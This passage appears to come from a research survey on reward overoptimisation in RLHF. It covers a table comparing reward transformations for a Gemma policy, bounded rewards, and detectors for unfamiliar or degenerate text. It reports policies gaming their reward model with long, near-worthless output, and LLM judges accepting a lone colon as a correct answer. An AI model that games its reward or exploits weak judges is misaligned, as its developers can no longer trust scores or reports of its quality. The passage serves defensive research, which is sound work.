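The group trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy on about 33,000 prompts and compared nine versions of the reward. DeepSeek-V3 judged the resulting answers against the starting model's, with an adjustment for length.

| Reward | Win rate over starting model | Length relative to starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 2.2× |
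| Standardised by running average and spread | 0.03% | 3.5× |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the average | 0% | 3.4× |
| Extra regularisation of the reward model | 0% | 2.1× |
| ODIN's quality head | 0% | 4.1× |
| Logarithm of the sigmoid, set against a high reference score | 47.6% | 1.7× |
| One model made by averaging five models' weights | 60.7% | 1.2× |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3× |
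| Sigmoid of the gap to the reference | 70.8% | 1.3× |

A win rate near zero is far worse than ordinary overoptimisation. When the policy was trained on the unmodified reward, its score on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations graded out of 10, fell from 4.6 to 1.9. Much of its output must therefore have been nearly worthless. Clipping also bounds the reward, yet it failed, perhaps because its limits rose with the running average of the reward scores.

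These runs all used a weak KL penalty, which exaggerates the differences. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 with the unchanged reward improved the win rate, as did simply capping the score. The sigmoid barely improved a run's best checkpoint. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, so the developer didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

The sigmoid's benefit varied with the model and the training method. Gemma and Llama policies with 8 or 9 billion parameters collapsed on the unchanged reward and stayed stable with the sigmoid, but a Qwen policy didn't collapse with either. The effect was also smaller under GRPO, which doesn't train a separate network to predict future reward. Fu and colleagues conclude that steadier training of that network explains much of the gain, so the results are weaker evidence on whether the sigmoid keeps out overrated text.

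Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents the failure they describe under heavy-tailed errors, but the bound has to apply to each response. If a developer bounds only the average reward, a policy near the bound can improve only by lowering its KL penalty. With heavy-tailed errors, it can do this by returning almost entirely to the starting model's behaviour and keeping the average up with a few extremely overrated responses.

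### Recognising unfamiliar text

A more direct safeguard lowers the score of text unlike the reward model's training data. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, a small network learns to predict the reward model's internal vector for typical responses. It predicts poorly for unusual responses, so the method subtracts the squared prediction error, times a weight λ, from the score.

The tests used a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy and an OpenAssistant reward model to choose among 512 answers. On grade-school arithmetic, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 81.1%. The detector was trained only on arithmetic, but it also helped on BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of reasoning problems, where accuracy rose from 1.7% to 11.0%. Picking the most typical answer without using the reward model did better still, at 22.1%, so the reward model evidently lowered accuracy when choosing among so many answers to these problems.

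Checking whether text resembles the training data works less well for loops and stock phrases, because they consist of ordinary words. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), some policies wrote less varied responses that were closer to the centre of the reward model's training data, but an ensemble's uncertainty about those responses rose. A detector based on distance from the centre would not have flagged these policies, although the ensemble did.

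Some reward models now estimate their own uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates a margin of error for each score and gives uncertain scores less weight in training. It sets the margins using held-out examples from the training distribution, and according to the paper, they may become unreliable if the policy moves far from that distribution. Degenerate text is often that far from it, so the margins may be unreliable for such text.

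*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) measures how far each pair of responses lies from the training data and sends only the distant pairs to a stronger LLM judge, because judging every pair would cost too much. This should work well for gibberish, which is easy to recognise as unfamiliar and which a strong judge would probably reject. Whether it works for near-empty answers depends on the judge, since several large models have accepted a lone colon as correct.
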